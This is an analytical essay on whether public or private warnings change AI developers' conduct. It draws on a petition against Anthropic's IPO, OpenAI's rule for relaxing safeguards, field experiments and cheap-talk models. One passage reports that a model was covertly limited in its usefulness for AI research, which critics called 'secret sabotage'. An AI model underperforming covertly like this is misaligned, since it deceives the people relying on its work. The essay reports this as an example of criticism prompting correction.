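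The signatories asked readers to "reject" what they called Anthropic's reckless attempt to amass power, but did not say what the company could do to satisfy them. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed, went further and urged people to think twice before buying the shares. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Investors had only a day to consider the statement, and an investor who took it seriously could still have expected to make money.

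Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but it had answered most of the charges before. On the pause commitment, Fortune (2026) quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while competitors continued. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, after a departing researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives", it defended its record and said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

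The chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer answer in October to a critic named Nathan Calvin. As thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed decisions that had lost the company money or political favour, including strict filtering of biology requests, a delay to the Mythos model, a dispute with the US military, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These sacrifices are real, but they do not answer the charge about self-improvement. A company can be more careful than its rivals and still be doing something too dangerous for anyone to do, which is what many of the signatories believe.

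At least 80 prominent people had signed the statement when it appeared. Within days it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. Publicity alone would bring in some of them, but we would also expect this growth if people had kept their doubts to themselves until they saw who else shared them. Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but would not sign for fear of damaging relationships or losing funding.

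### OpenAI's rule on a rival's unsafe release

OpenAI has said in advance what it might do, and what it might announce, if a competitor released a dangerous model without proper safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing route to such harm, and "Critical" capability if it opens up a new one. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards at each level.

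A section headed "Marginal risk" covers the possibility that another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own precautions would then protect the world less, because someone who wanted dangerous help could get it elsewhere. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself, on these conditions:

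- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI commits only to announcing its own change publicly. It does not promise to warn anyone about the competitor, name it, publish the evidence against it or speak before the change takes effect. OpenAI would struggle to show that its safeguards were better without identifying the competitor, but the framework does not specify who would receive that information.

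The third condition limits how far standards can fall only if the other developer has some safeguards. If it has none, almost any precaution would count as more protective. The main limit is then the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

A researcher who publicly proves that one developer has been careless might help another justify being less careful. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers other companies' dangerous models and "any public evidence" of their safeguards. The clause that sets out this process drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later complained of a "moving goalpost" after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend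 on what competitors did.

Even so, the duty to announce is valuable. If OpenAI relaxed its rules quietly, other developers might suspect it had relaxed them more than it had, and lower their own standards in response. An announcement lets customers and regulators object, and gives them a reason to examine the developer OpenAI is reacting to.

OpenAI may soon change the clause. It said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 version.

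### Objections to publicity

**It is selective.** The MisAnthropic Statement singled out Anthropic, which the Future of Life Institute ranks first for safety, although three of its largest competitors had also retreated from pledges to pause. The Center for AI Safety answers that Anthropic has worked hardest to be seen as responsible and has so far escaped much criticism, partly because its leaders fund most of the organisations that might otherwise speak up. This answer has some merit, because a warning adds more where people are complacent. But choosing targets this way also means that outsiders cannot judge a company's safety by how much criticism it attracts.

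Critics can reduce the problem by applying one standard to everyone. The Future of Life Institute grades all nine companies on the same 37 indicators, and gives failing grades to one American, one Chinese and one European developer. The institute advocates for AI safety and is not a neutral body, and its president, Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. The independent panel nevertheless gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, which suggests that his opinion did not determine the result. The ranking is also compatible with the statement, because the best company in a poor field may still be unsafe.

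Publicity may also make a company less willing to change, because a company that has defended itself in public will lose face if it later gives in. Elon Musk accused Grok's critics in the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship, yet X tightened its rules within days. Anthropic has also changed course under public criticism. Researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" over a policy that covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, and it withdrew the policy in June 2026, a day after releasing the model (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

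In October, critics attacked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted because it would have overridden parts of state law. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, promised to revise that part and make clearer that states would keep an important role. Thezvi thought the response was inadequate, but the company had conceded a specific point.

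In both cases Anthropic could give critics some of what they wanted without abandoning its strategy. The November signatories condemned the strategy itself, so a small correction could not have satisfied them. Someone who mainly wants a problem fixed should therefore criticise a particular decision and say how to fix it. These examples are not enough to establish how often publicity works, and experiments in other industries provide better evidence.

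A selfish motive does not make a checkable safety warning false, although competitors have reasons to exaggerate one another's failings. Anyone could see that xAI had not published a system card, even if OpenAI stood to gain from pointing it out. Some people nevertheless regard public safety warnings as marketing. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company frightened people to get rules that suited it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) considered this a convenient argument for the company's opponents and judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said.

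Marketing is a greater danger in the criticized developer's reply than in the criticism itself, because the developer can answer a complaint about its public record by improving only that record. A critic can make this harder by asking for a result the developer does not control, such as a test by an outside laboratory that is free to publish its findings.

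## Which channel changes the warned developer's behaviour

Nobody has run an experiment comparing private and public warnings to AI developers. One would be hard to design because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a developer that had just faced public criticism would probably treat its next private warning differently. The best evidence comes from factories, hospitals, workplaces, software companies and diplomacy. Most of it favours publicity, but publicity often worked by prompting someone who already had power over the target to act, and AI developers do not always have anyone with that power over them.

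### The same complaint, made publicly or privately

The closest experiment, reported in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024), took place in China between May and December 2020. It involved the 24,620 large industrial plants that the government monitors continuously. Sensors at these plants send hourly readings to public websites, so officials and citizens can see when a plant breaks its legal emission limit.

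The researchers randomly assigned a seventh of the plants to public appeals, five-sevenths to private appeals and the remaining seventh to a control group. When a plant assigned to appeals broke its limit, a volunteer complained. Public appeals were posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that tagged the local environmental regulator. For private appeals, volunteers sent the regulator a direct message, used a government website or hotline, or phoned the plant itself. All appeals had the same core message. The volunteers filed 2,941 appeals over the eight months.

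On an average day, 0.94% of the control plants broke a limit. Public appeals reduced this rate by about 62%, and private appeals by about 24%. Public appeals also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2%, and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. The effects of private appeals on both were much smaller and could have been due to chance.

The researchers found no detectable difference between the effects of complaining privately to the regulator and complaining privately to the plant, and doing both added little. This is a reason to doubt that privately warning officials about an AI system will always achieve more than privately warning its developer.

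Local regulators told the researchers that they were under pressure both to protect economic growth and to prevent unrest. A private complaint gave them little reason to trouble an important employer, while a public one carried some risk of protest. To test this explanation, the researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. Regulators were about 40% more likely to reply to the promoted posts, wrote replies twice as long, and were nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site. The posts did not lead other citizens to file more complaints, so officials seem to have reacted to the possibility of wider anger.

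Threats had much less effect. In half of the direct messages on Weibo, the volunteer warned the regulator that they would go to higher officials if it did not act. The researchers also tested threats to contact newspapers. Neither threat clearly increased regulators' efforts, although some of the estimates for newspapers were imprecise. A threat from an unknown volunteer is easier to ignore than Project Zero's disclosure deadlines, because software vendors have seen the team publish many times.

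The researchers tested whether regulators simply moved their attention from some plants to others by assigning 95% of plants to appeals in some cities and 70% in the rest. Plants in the control group did not pollute noticeably more in the cities with more appeals, and sulphur dioxide in the air there was about 3.5% lower, though this estimate is noisy. Criticising one AI developer likewise need not reduce scrutiny of its rivals, at least if the regulator has time for all of them.

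Each plant in the experiment had broken a numerical limit, a sensor had recorded the violation, and the local regulator could inspect and punish the plant. Someone who complains that an AI developer tested its model too lightly usually has no such limit to cite, and there is often no official with clear power to act.

According to China Dialogue's *People power*, regulators have to confirm a sensor reading on site before they can punish a plant, and many local offices lack the staff to do this quickly. The raw sensor data showed 12,596 violations during the experiment, but the researchers confirmed only 5,366 after removing false alarms.

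The plants also had an easy way to comply. The researchers joined inspectors on a few visits and found that almost all the large plants already had the equipment to meet the limits, but sometimes switched it off to save money. After public appeals, plants tended to fall well below the limit, as we would expect if managers had switched the equipment back on. An AI developer under pressure can likewise run a test it skipped or restore a filter it removed, but it cannot make a model immune to every jailbreak.

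In one respect, the results probably understate what a private warning could do about AI. The pollution readings were already public, so regulators and plants learned from the appeals only that somebody objected. An AI developer may not know about a jailbreak until it is warned, and may fix it simply because it has learned of it.

### Hospitals with poor scores

*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) describes a Wisconsin study in which private reports did give hospitals new information. In the autumn of 2001 an employers' cooperative published *QualityCounts*, a report that compared deaths and complications at 24 hospitals with the numbers expected for their patients. The cooperative put it in the Madison newspaper and sent it to employees' homes. The researchers then randomly assigned the state's 98 other general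 hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report.

About nine months after the report came out, the researchers asked hospitals which of seven measures they were taking to improve obstetric care. Hospitals in the public report named 3.4 on average, those with private reports 2.5 and those with no report 2.0. The gap was wider among hospitals with poor obstetric scores. Many of these hospitals blamed their scores on bleeding after childbirth. Among the poor scorers, 88% of those in the public report were working to reduce it, compared with 27% of those with private reports and 9% of those with no report.

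Managers at the publicly graded hospitals also resented the report more. They rated the validity of its data at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 at hospitals with private reports. The publicly graded hospitals with the worst scores trusted the data least but were doing the most to improve. Similarly, a company that attacks a public warning may still be acting on it.

Two years later the researchers checked whether patients had benefited (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005, *Hospital Performance Reports*). Of the eight hospitals that started with poor public scores for obstetrics, only one still had a poor score. Among poor scorers with private reports, about two-thirds had not improved, and the share was nearly as high among those with no report. But when the researchers adjusted for hospital size in a second analysis, they found no significant difference between public and private reports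 unless they left out one large hospital whose performance had declined. In that analysis private reports also did better than no report. Publicity probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the first comparison suggests, particularly because the 24 hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random.

Patients did not move to better hospitals. Only 4% of the people who came across the report soon after it appeared used it to choose or recommend a hospital. But people who had come across it were better at naming the poor performers, and the hospitals had expected their image to suffer more than their market share. A warning about an AI developer could therefore have some effect even if few customers leave, provided the developer's managers care what people think of them. The hospitals were all non-profits that depended partly on donations, though, and a company under pressure to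 raise revenue may care less what people think.

A larger trial in Ontario, reported in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009), was less encouraging. It randomly assigned 86 hospital organisations to have their results published in either January 2004 or September 2005. The report cards showed how often each hospital gave patients the recommended treatment for heart attacks and heart failure. More than 100 television, radio and newspaper stories covered the first release, with an estimated audience of over 12 million.

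The researchers then examined the records of patients treated between April 2004 and March 2005, before the second group's results came out. Early publication raised the share of recommended care that patients received by an estimated 1.5 percentage points for heart attack (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.1) and 0.6 points for heart failure (−4.5 to 5.7). Neither difference was statistically significant.

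Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were 2.5 percentage points lower in the group with early report cards. This would be an important benefit if publication caused it, but the result only just reached statistical significance and was one of many secondary measures. The researchers suggested that several small local changes might together have reduced deaths, but chance is another plausible explanation.

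The two hospital studies disagree less than they appear to, because publicity led hospitals to report more effort in both places. In Ontario, 73% of hospitals with early report cards told the researchers that they had started improving heart attack care in response, compared with 47% of those that received them later. The extra effort did not clearly change the treatment patients received. However, an effect would have been harder to detect because the newest data were almost three years old when published, and some hospitals in the later group started making improvements after hearing about the first release.

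We can also learn little about private warnings from the Ontario trial, because no group received only a private report. The trial compared hospitals that got an early public report card with hospitals that waited for theirs, and every hospital in the early group had seen its own data privately three months before publication.

The Ontario results show how easily one can give publicity too much credit. Heart attack care improved by 8.2 points between the two periods at hospitals with early report cards, but it also improved by 7.1 points at hospitals still waiting for theirs. Someone who had looked only at the first group would have judged the report cards a success. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, includes a before-and-after study of a US government website that found gains of between 3.3 and 8.8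 points in hospital care. Given the Ontario results, some of those gains might have happened without the website. We should be equally cautious about crediting competitors' complaints for the safety documents xAI later published, since nobody knows what it would have published without them.

### Effects on companies the warning does not name

A public warning may change the behaviour of other companies more than that of the company it names. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a standard policy for issuing press releases about employers that had broken safety rules. It generally issued one if an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, and it did not tell the public about these thresholds. Workplaces with penalties just above the threshold were probably much like those just below it, but were more likely to appear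 in the local newspaper.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold to estimate the effect of the publicity, and found that other workplaces broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release. An earlier draft (Johnson, 2017) reported 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, and put the equivalent number of inspections at 40 or more. Both versions found a large effect, but the number of inspections depends heavily on the method of calculation.

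Employers seem to have responded because workers who could bargain used the news to demand safer conditions, or because employers expected them to. In the draft's data, workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions, whether or not their own staff were unionised, and did not improve where unions were weak. According to an article by the American Economic Association, the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect, though workers now also use social media to publicise bad practices.

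AI developers have few unions, but they compete for researchers who can easily find another job, and these researchers could put similar pressure on them. Developers also follow news about one another closely, so a warning about one would reach the others even without local newspaper coverage.

However, OSHA's press releases described violations that its own inspectors had found and penalised, so an employer reading about a neighbour's fine could reasonably worry about being inspected next. When a researcher criticises an AI developer on social media, the developer's competitors learn that they might be criticised too, which is usually less frightening than a fine.

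### How disclosure affects software repairs

The targets most like AI developers are software companies. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after flaws became public. For vendors that had not yet released a patch, disclosure raised the chance of their doing so at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

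As an invented example, suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of finishing a patch on any given day while the flaw is secret. Half of such flaws would have a patch within about 34 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 5%, half would have one within about 14 days.

The study was observational, so the flaws that became public early may have differed from the others. For instance, finders might publish sooner when attackers already know about a flaw, and vendors would hurry to fix such a flaw anyway. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and the researchers accounted for severity, but they could not measure every difference.

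A study of software vendors found that they responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not published. CERT/CC may have chosen more important flaws, but vendors may also have responded faster because it had checked the reports and knew whom to contact. AI has no coordinator with the same standing, so developers may respond more slowly to a warning about a model than vendors would to a similar warning about ordinary software.

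Of all the evidence from other fields, this applies best to a jailbreak or a data-theft flaw that the developer knows how to fix. It has little bearing on a model released without proper tests, because disclosure can only speed up a fix that the company is able to make. Disclosure that speeds up a patch can also expose users to attack until the patch is released.

### Giving in without losing face

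Diplomats often make demands in private because a government can then give way without looking weak. Political scientists long had trouble explaining why this works. A leader who threatens another country in public and then does nothing will look foolish at home, so a public threat is more believable. A leader can easily drop a private threat, so one might expect the other government to ignore it.

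*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) explains this with a model in which both leaders answer to an audience at home. One leader makes a demand, publicly or privately, and the other gives in or resists. If the other resists, the first must carry out the threat or back down. When the demand is public, a leader who backs down or gives in loses face. When it is private, neither does, so the threat is less believable but giving in is easier. Kurizaki showed that a private threat can therefore be as effective as a fully believable public one.

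A simplified version fits a warning to an AI developer. Let *r* be the developer's loss from doing what the warner asks, and *f* its extra loss from being seen to give in. The developer believes that if it refuses, the warner will take a further step, such as going to a regulator, with probability *q*. Let *h* be the developer's loss from that step. The developer gives in to a private demand if *r* < *qh*, and to a public one if *r* + *f* < *qh*. But *q* is normally higher when the demand is public, because the warner would also look foolish if it did nothing.

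Suppose the repair costs $2 million and the warner's next step would cost the developer $10 million. The outcomes, with costs in millions of dollars, are:

| Demand | Chance of a further step | Expected cost of refusing | Cost of giving in | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, from a warner it takes seriously | 30% | 3 | 2 | Gives in |
| Private, from a warner it does not | 10% | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
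| Public, with a large loss of face (5) | 60% | 6 | 7 | Refuses |
| Public, with a small loss of face (1) | 60% | 6 | 3 | Gives in |

Publicity helps if it adds more to the harm a developer expects from refusing than to the harm it expects from giving in. A private demand still needs to carry a consequence for refusal. For years, managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant could have accepted the industry's private criticism without public embarrassment, but they had little reason to expect consequences if they did not.

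A company loses face when it visibly concedes, but it can often respond to public criticism without doing so. The Wisconsin hospitals could reduce bleeding after childbirth while still saying that the report was unfair. A Chinese plant could turn its equipment back on without announcing anything. Critics can make it easier for an AI developer to give in by asking for an outside test instead of an admission of recklessness.

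A demand can also be private when compliance is bound to be public. Officials quietly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but every user would have noticed that the model was gone. Kurizaki's mechanism is more helpful before a release, when a developer can delay the launch by a few weeks without giving a reason.

Governments and companies differ in ways that affect *f*. Voters may punish a leader for yielding to a foreign power, but customers will often be pleased that a company has fixed a dangerous product. Investors and staff may be less pleased if the company has spent months telling them its critics are wrong.

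### When publicity makes private bargaining possible

Public pressure can also lead to a private deal. In 2015 the US government campaigned to free twenty women whom other governments were holding as political prisoners, and published their names and stories. *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy* (Myrick and Weinstein, 2022) compared how often governments freed these women with how often they freed other women on a longer list that the State Department had considered, and women imprisoned at the same time in the same countries. Both comparisons suggested that the campaign was highly effective.

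The researchers expected that publicity might have embarrassed the governments holding the women, or led other people abroad to put pressure on those governments. They interviewed US officials and examined media coverage, and found little evidence of either. Publicity seems to have worked mainly inside the US government. The campaign strengthened the position of officials who wanted to help the women against competing colleagues who gave priority to trade or security. The officials who wanted to help could then bargain privately, offering the other governments something in return.

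The campaign's organisers might have chosen women whose release already looked likely. Comparing them with others on the longer list reduces this problem but does not remove it, because officials still chose who went on the final list. There were also only twenty cases.

Even so, the explanation fits the Chinese experiment, where public posts led regulators to use powers they already had. Public criticism of an AI developer may have little direct effect on its managers but still help an official, an investor or a large customer who already wanted to act, and who can then negotiate with the developer in private. The public warning would deserve some credit for the result, though observers might attribute it entirely to the private talks.

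### Critics whom a target can afford to defy

Publicity can backfire if supporters reward the target for resisting. Terman (2023), in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, argues that this often happens when a government criticises a rival's human rights record. People in the criticised country may see the complaint as an attack on the nation and support their leader for rejecting it. Criticism from an ally is harder to dismiss as hostile, and the leader also has a valuable relationship to lose. But the ally wants to protect that relationship too, so allies tend to criticise each other less.

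*The Relational Politics of Shaming* (Terman and Voeten, 2018) examines a United Nations process in which governments review one another's human rights records. Governments were gentler with their strategic partners, but they were more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than substantively the same recommendation from a country with weaker ties to them. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, and governments may find it easy to make promises to their partners, so this is better evidence of what governments say in response to criticism than of how they then treat their citizens.

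An AI developer's competitors resemble rival states in some ways. The developer can tell its staff and customers that a competitor wants to slow it down, and many will find this plausible. A cloud provider that sells the developer's models, or a company that has built its products on them, is closer to an ally. It loses money if the developer's reputation suffers, so it may stay quiet, but any criticism it does make is harder to explain away. It can also take its business elsewhere.

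Defying a warning helps a developer only if the people it depends on take its side. Musk could attack the British government in front of sympathetic followers, but X still had to operate under British law. DeepSeek's customers in China had much less reason to care about a critical American evaluation, and American officials could do little to them.

### What a warning needs in order to work

In the cases where outside pressure worked, the target usually knew what it was supposed to do, outsiders could show that it had not done it, and someone with influence over the target could press the point:

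| Case | What the critics wanted | How they could show a failure | Who could press the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese plants | Emissions below a legal limit | Sensor readings and an inspection | The local regulator |
| Wisconsin hospitals | Fewer deaths and complications | Patient records, adjusted for risk | Donors, doctors and local opinion |
| US workplaces | Compliance with safety rules | Inspectors' findings | Workers, where unions were strong |
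| Software vendors | A patch | A repeat of the attack | Customers at risk |
| Political prisoners | The release of a named woman | Her continued imprisonment | US officials who could offer something in return |

For a public appeal to work, its target also had to care about it. Chinese regulators with three years or less left in their five-year terms, and so closer to a possible promotion, responded more to public appeals than regulators who had recently started. This evidence is only suggestive, but it fits what regulators said about their careers. Plants that made consumer goods did not clearly respond more than other plants, which suggests that managers worried less about shoppers than about inspectors.

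Complaints about AI developers vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. A missing safety report is easy to prove, and in California the attorney general can seek a penalty. It is harder to prove that a company's tests were poor, but critics could make that complaint easier to judge by naming a test the company should have run and a result that would have ruled out release.

A private warning is most likely to change the developer's behaviour when the developer did not know about the problem and can fix it cheaply. If managers already know and have decided to go ahead, as when two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring, a second private warning adds little unless ignoring it has consequences. Warning a closed group of firms has the same weakness if its members cannot penalise one another, whereas the nuclear industry's inspectors could at least affect a plant's insurance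 premiums.

The effect of a confidential report to a government depends on whether officials want to use their powers. Chinese regulators had the sensor data and the authority to punish plants, but often did so only after somebody complained publicly. Officials may be more willing to act when the danger concerns national security, and in the Fable 5 case they acted within a day. That speed reflects what they feared in that case more than how officials respond to confidential reports in general.

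Public warnings can change a developer's behaviour without a regulator if employees, customers or investors are willing to act on them. The OSHA evidence suggests that employees need some bargaining power to do this, and the hospital evidence suggests that customers may remember a warning without changing what they buy. A critic without support from any of these groups can put little pressure on the developer by going public, though publishing may still help people protect themselves.

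## Whether a competitor's warning can be believed

A company that trains frontier models has the staff and computing power to find a serious flaw in a rival's model. It also stands to win customers if the rival has to withdraw that model. Someone who hears its warning cannot easily tell whether the company has good reason to worry or is exaggerating to win business, because the warning may sound the same either way.

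### Who else is listening

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and listeners can't verify it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when a listener should believe such a claim, and whether making it in public helps. In the model, one speaker knows which of two situations is real, and two listeners don't. Each listener chooses between two actions, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two choices.

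A competitor's warning carries information only if the competitor has no incentive to lie, whether or not the other developer's conduct is unsafe. If the competitor would give the same warning either way, a sensible listener ignores it and acts on what they already believed.

For a warning about a rival, the two situations are that the rival's model is unsafe and that it is safe. Suppose the warner gets nothing by keeping quiet. Its warning is then informative if it gains from being believed when the model is unsafe and loses from being believed when the model is safe. A public warning brings in a second audience, so the warner adds up its gains and losses from both. Two invented examples show that the second audience can make the warning more believable or less:

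| Who hears the warning | Warner's payoff if the model is unsafe | Warner's payoff if it is safe | Is the warning informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government only | 3 | 2 | No |
| Government and public | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Yes |
| Developer only | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Developer and its customers | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 + 2 = 1 | No |

In the first example, the warner wants the government to restrict the rival's model. A restriction is worth 3 to the warner if the model is unsafe and 2 if it is safe, so the warner would call for one in either case and officials learn nothing from a private warning. If the warning is public, people eventually learn whether it was true. They reward the warner a little for an accurate warning and punish it heavily for a false one. The punishment for a false warning outweighs the benefit of the restriction, so officials can believe a public warning even though they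 should ignore the same warning made privately.

The second example starts with a private warning to the developer about a flaw. If the flaw is real, the developer repairs it and the whole industry avoids a scandal, which is worth 1 to the warner. If it isn't, the developer's engineers waste a week and stop listening to the warner, who loses 1. The warner gains only if the warning is true, so the developer can believe it. But if customers hear the warning too, some of them switch to the warner's product whether or not the flaw is real. This is worth another 2 to the warner, so even a false warning gains it 1, and the developer can no longer tell from the warning whether the flaw is real.

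Farrell and Gibbons call the first effect discipline and the second subversion. One of their examples of subversion is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it. They also describe a case in which neither audience can believe the speaker in private but both can in public. A firm always wants lenders to think it is doing well and its union to think it is doing badly. When it speaks to both at once, its incentives to overstate and understate its performance may cancel out.

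Making a warning public makes it more credible if the extra audience would punish the competitor for a false alarm, and less credible if that audience would reward the competitor for any alarm, true or false.

The punishment also has to be likely. Suppose that in the first example the public learns the truth with probability *p* and otherwise doesn't react. A false public warning is then worth 2 − 3*p* to the warner, which is negative only if *p* is above two-thirds. A company that publishes an accusation but keeps the evidence secret lowers *p*, and its accusation may be no more believable than a private call.

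The model leaves out reputation, so the first example stretches it by counting the public's later reaction as part of the payoff. The model also allows only two situations, and with only two, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three types of speaker and found cases where private talk was informative but nobody could believe anything said in public. Flaws in AI models come in many degrees, so McLean's version may fit them better.

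Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that people shared more information in games where honesty was possible according to the theory, and that adding a second audience changed what they told the first.

Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should infer when someone says in private what they could have said in public. A developer who privately warns an official about a rival's model may be keeping a dangerous method away from attackers, or may be avoiding an audience that would check the claim.

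### What Amazon stood to gain and lose

A real warner's interests are harder to work out. By June 2026 Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that in April, two months before the warning, Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Amazon therefore has little obvious reason to damage Anthropic.

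But Amazon sells its own models too. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors in October that the big cloud providers compete with it and might favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity. Amazon also has many government customers, and may have wanted to look helpful to an administration already at odds with Anthropic.

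The sums of money suggest that Amazon had more to lose than to gain from a false alarm, though a suspension of a few weeks does little harm to a ten-year contract. Amazon's chief executive also reportedly said he was worried about every leading model, which would be unusual if he meant to attack one competitor. This evidence doesn't settle what Amazon's motive was.

A competitor's motive for giving a warning matters less than one might expect. Nobody seriously disputes that Fable 5 did what Amazon's researchers said it did. People disagreed about how much it mattered, and that is where a competitor has the most room to mislead. For example, it can report a true finding and leave out that its own model does the same thing.

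Outsiders cannot weigh the interests of the other companies that called officials, because those companies are unnamed. They also cannot tell whether the callers had tested Fable 5 themselves or had only heard about Amazon's report, in which case their calls added little to it.

### Closed-model firms on open models

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, though fierce competitors, were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies selling closed models would benefit if governments scrutinized open ones more closely. Critics including David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the result could be regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models.

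Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because once people have the files, the developer cannot cut off a user, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. In a more conciliatory reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company sees open models as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. The spokesperson also said that progress in Chinese open models was not an argument against openness. OpenAI has not explained how the framework would work.

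Readers can accept Amodei's factual point without trusting Anthropic. Developers cannot recall a downloaded model, and supporters of open models agree, since they value the fact that no single company controls who uses them. The companies' interests matter in the further claim that this fact justifies a restriction. To judge that claim, policymakers need to know how much extra harm open models make possible, and what researchers and smaller firms would lose without them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

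Anthropic's own interests had also shifted within a few weeks. In June it defended Fable 5 partly by showing that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Kimi as open-source, so this defense benefited from an open model's abilities looking routine. In July it suited the company for open models to look dangerous. Both positions can be true, because a model can be dangerous in other ways, but a legislator who heard only one would get a partial picture.

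A company's warning is easier to believe when it supports rules that would also bind the company itself. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, publish the findings and let the state's attorney general sue developers that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Anthropic's choice is some evidence of sincerity, although a large company can afford regular outside testing more easily than a small one.

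### The price of a false accusation

The law can make a false warning expensive. In the United States, the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor that misrepresents the company's product in advertising or promotion, generally without having to prove intent to deceive. For statements outside advertising, the company can sue for product disparagement, but it usually has to show that the competitor knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that the claim cost it money. Opinions, such as calling a developer "reckless," are hard to sue over, but a court could examine a factual claim such as "they ran no tests for biological risks."

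German competition law is stricter and generally requires a company that makes a damaging factual claim about a rival to be able to prove it. If the message is confidential and the sender or recipient has a legitimate interest in it, the rival has to prove instead that the claim was untrue.

In the second example, publicity made warnings uninformative, and liability can make them informative again. A false public warning was worth 1 to the warner. If the warner also expects to lose 2 in court when its claim is false, a false warning is worth −1, while a true one is still worth 3. However, an accurate warner may also have to pay lawyers to defend itself. A large developer can afford this, but a university laboratory may prefer to stay quiet to avoid the expense.

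A confidential call to officials is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a public warning, because the developer may never learn what the caller said. Lying to US federal officials about something material is a crime, but an honest mistake is not, and it would be very hard to prosecute a caller for making a true finding sound worse than it was.

### Evidence that does not depend on the warner

Listeners can avoid much of the problem by having someone else repeat the test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. Competitors warn about all 100, but also about 270 of the 900 sound models, so only 27% of their 370 warnings are correct. A neutral laboratory then checks each warning. It confirms 90% of the correct warnings and mistakenly confirms 10% of the false ones. Of the 117 warnings it confirms, 90, or 77%, are correct, even though the competitors are as biased as before.

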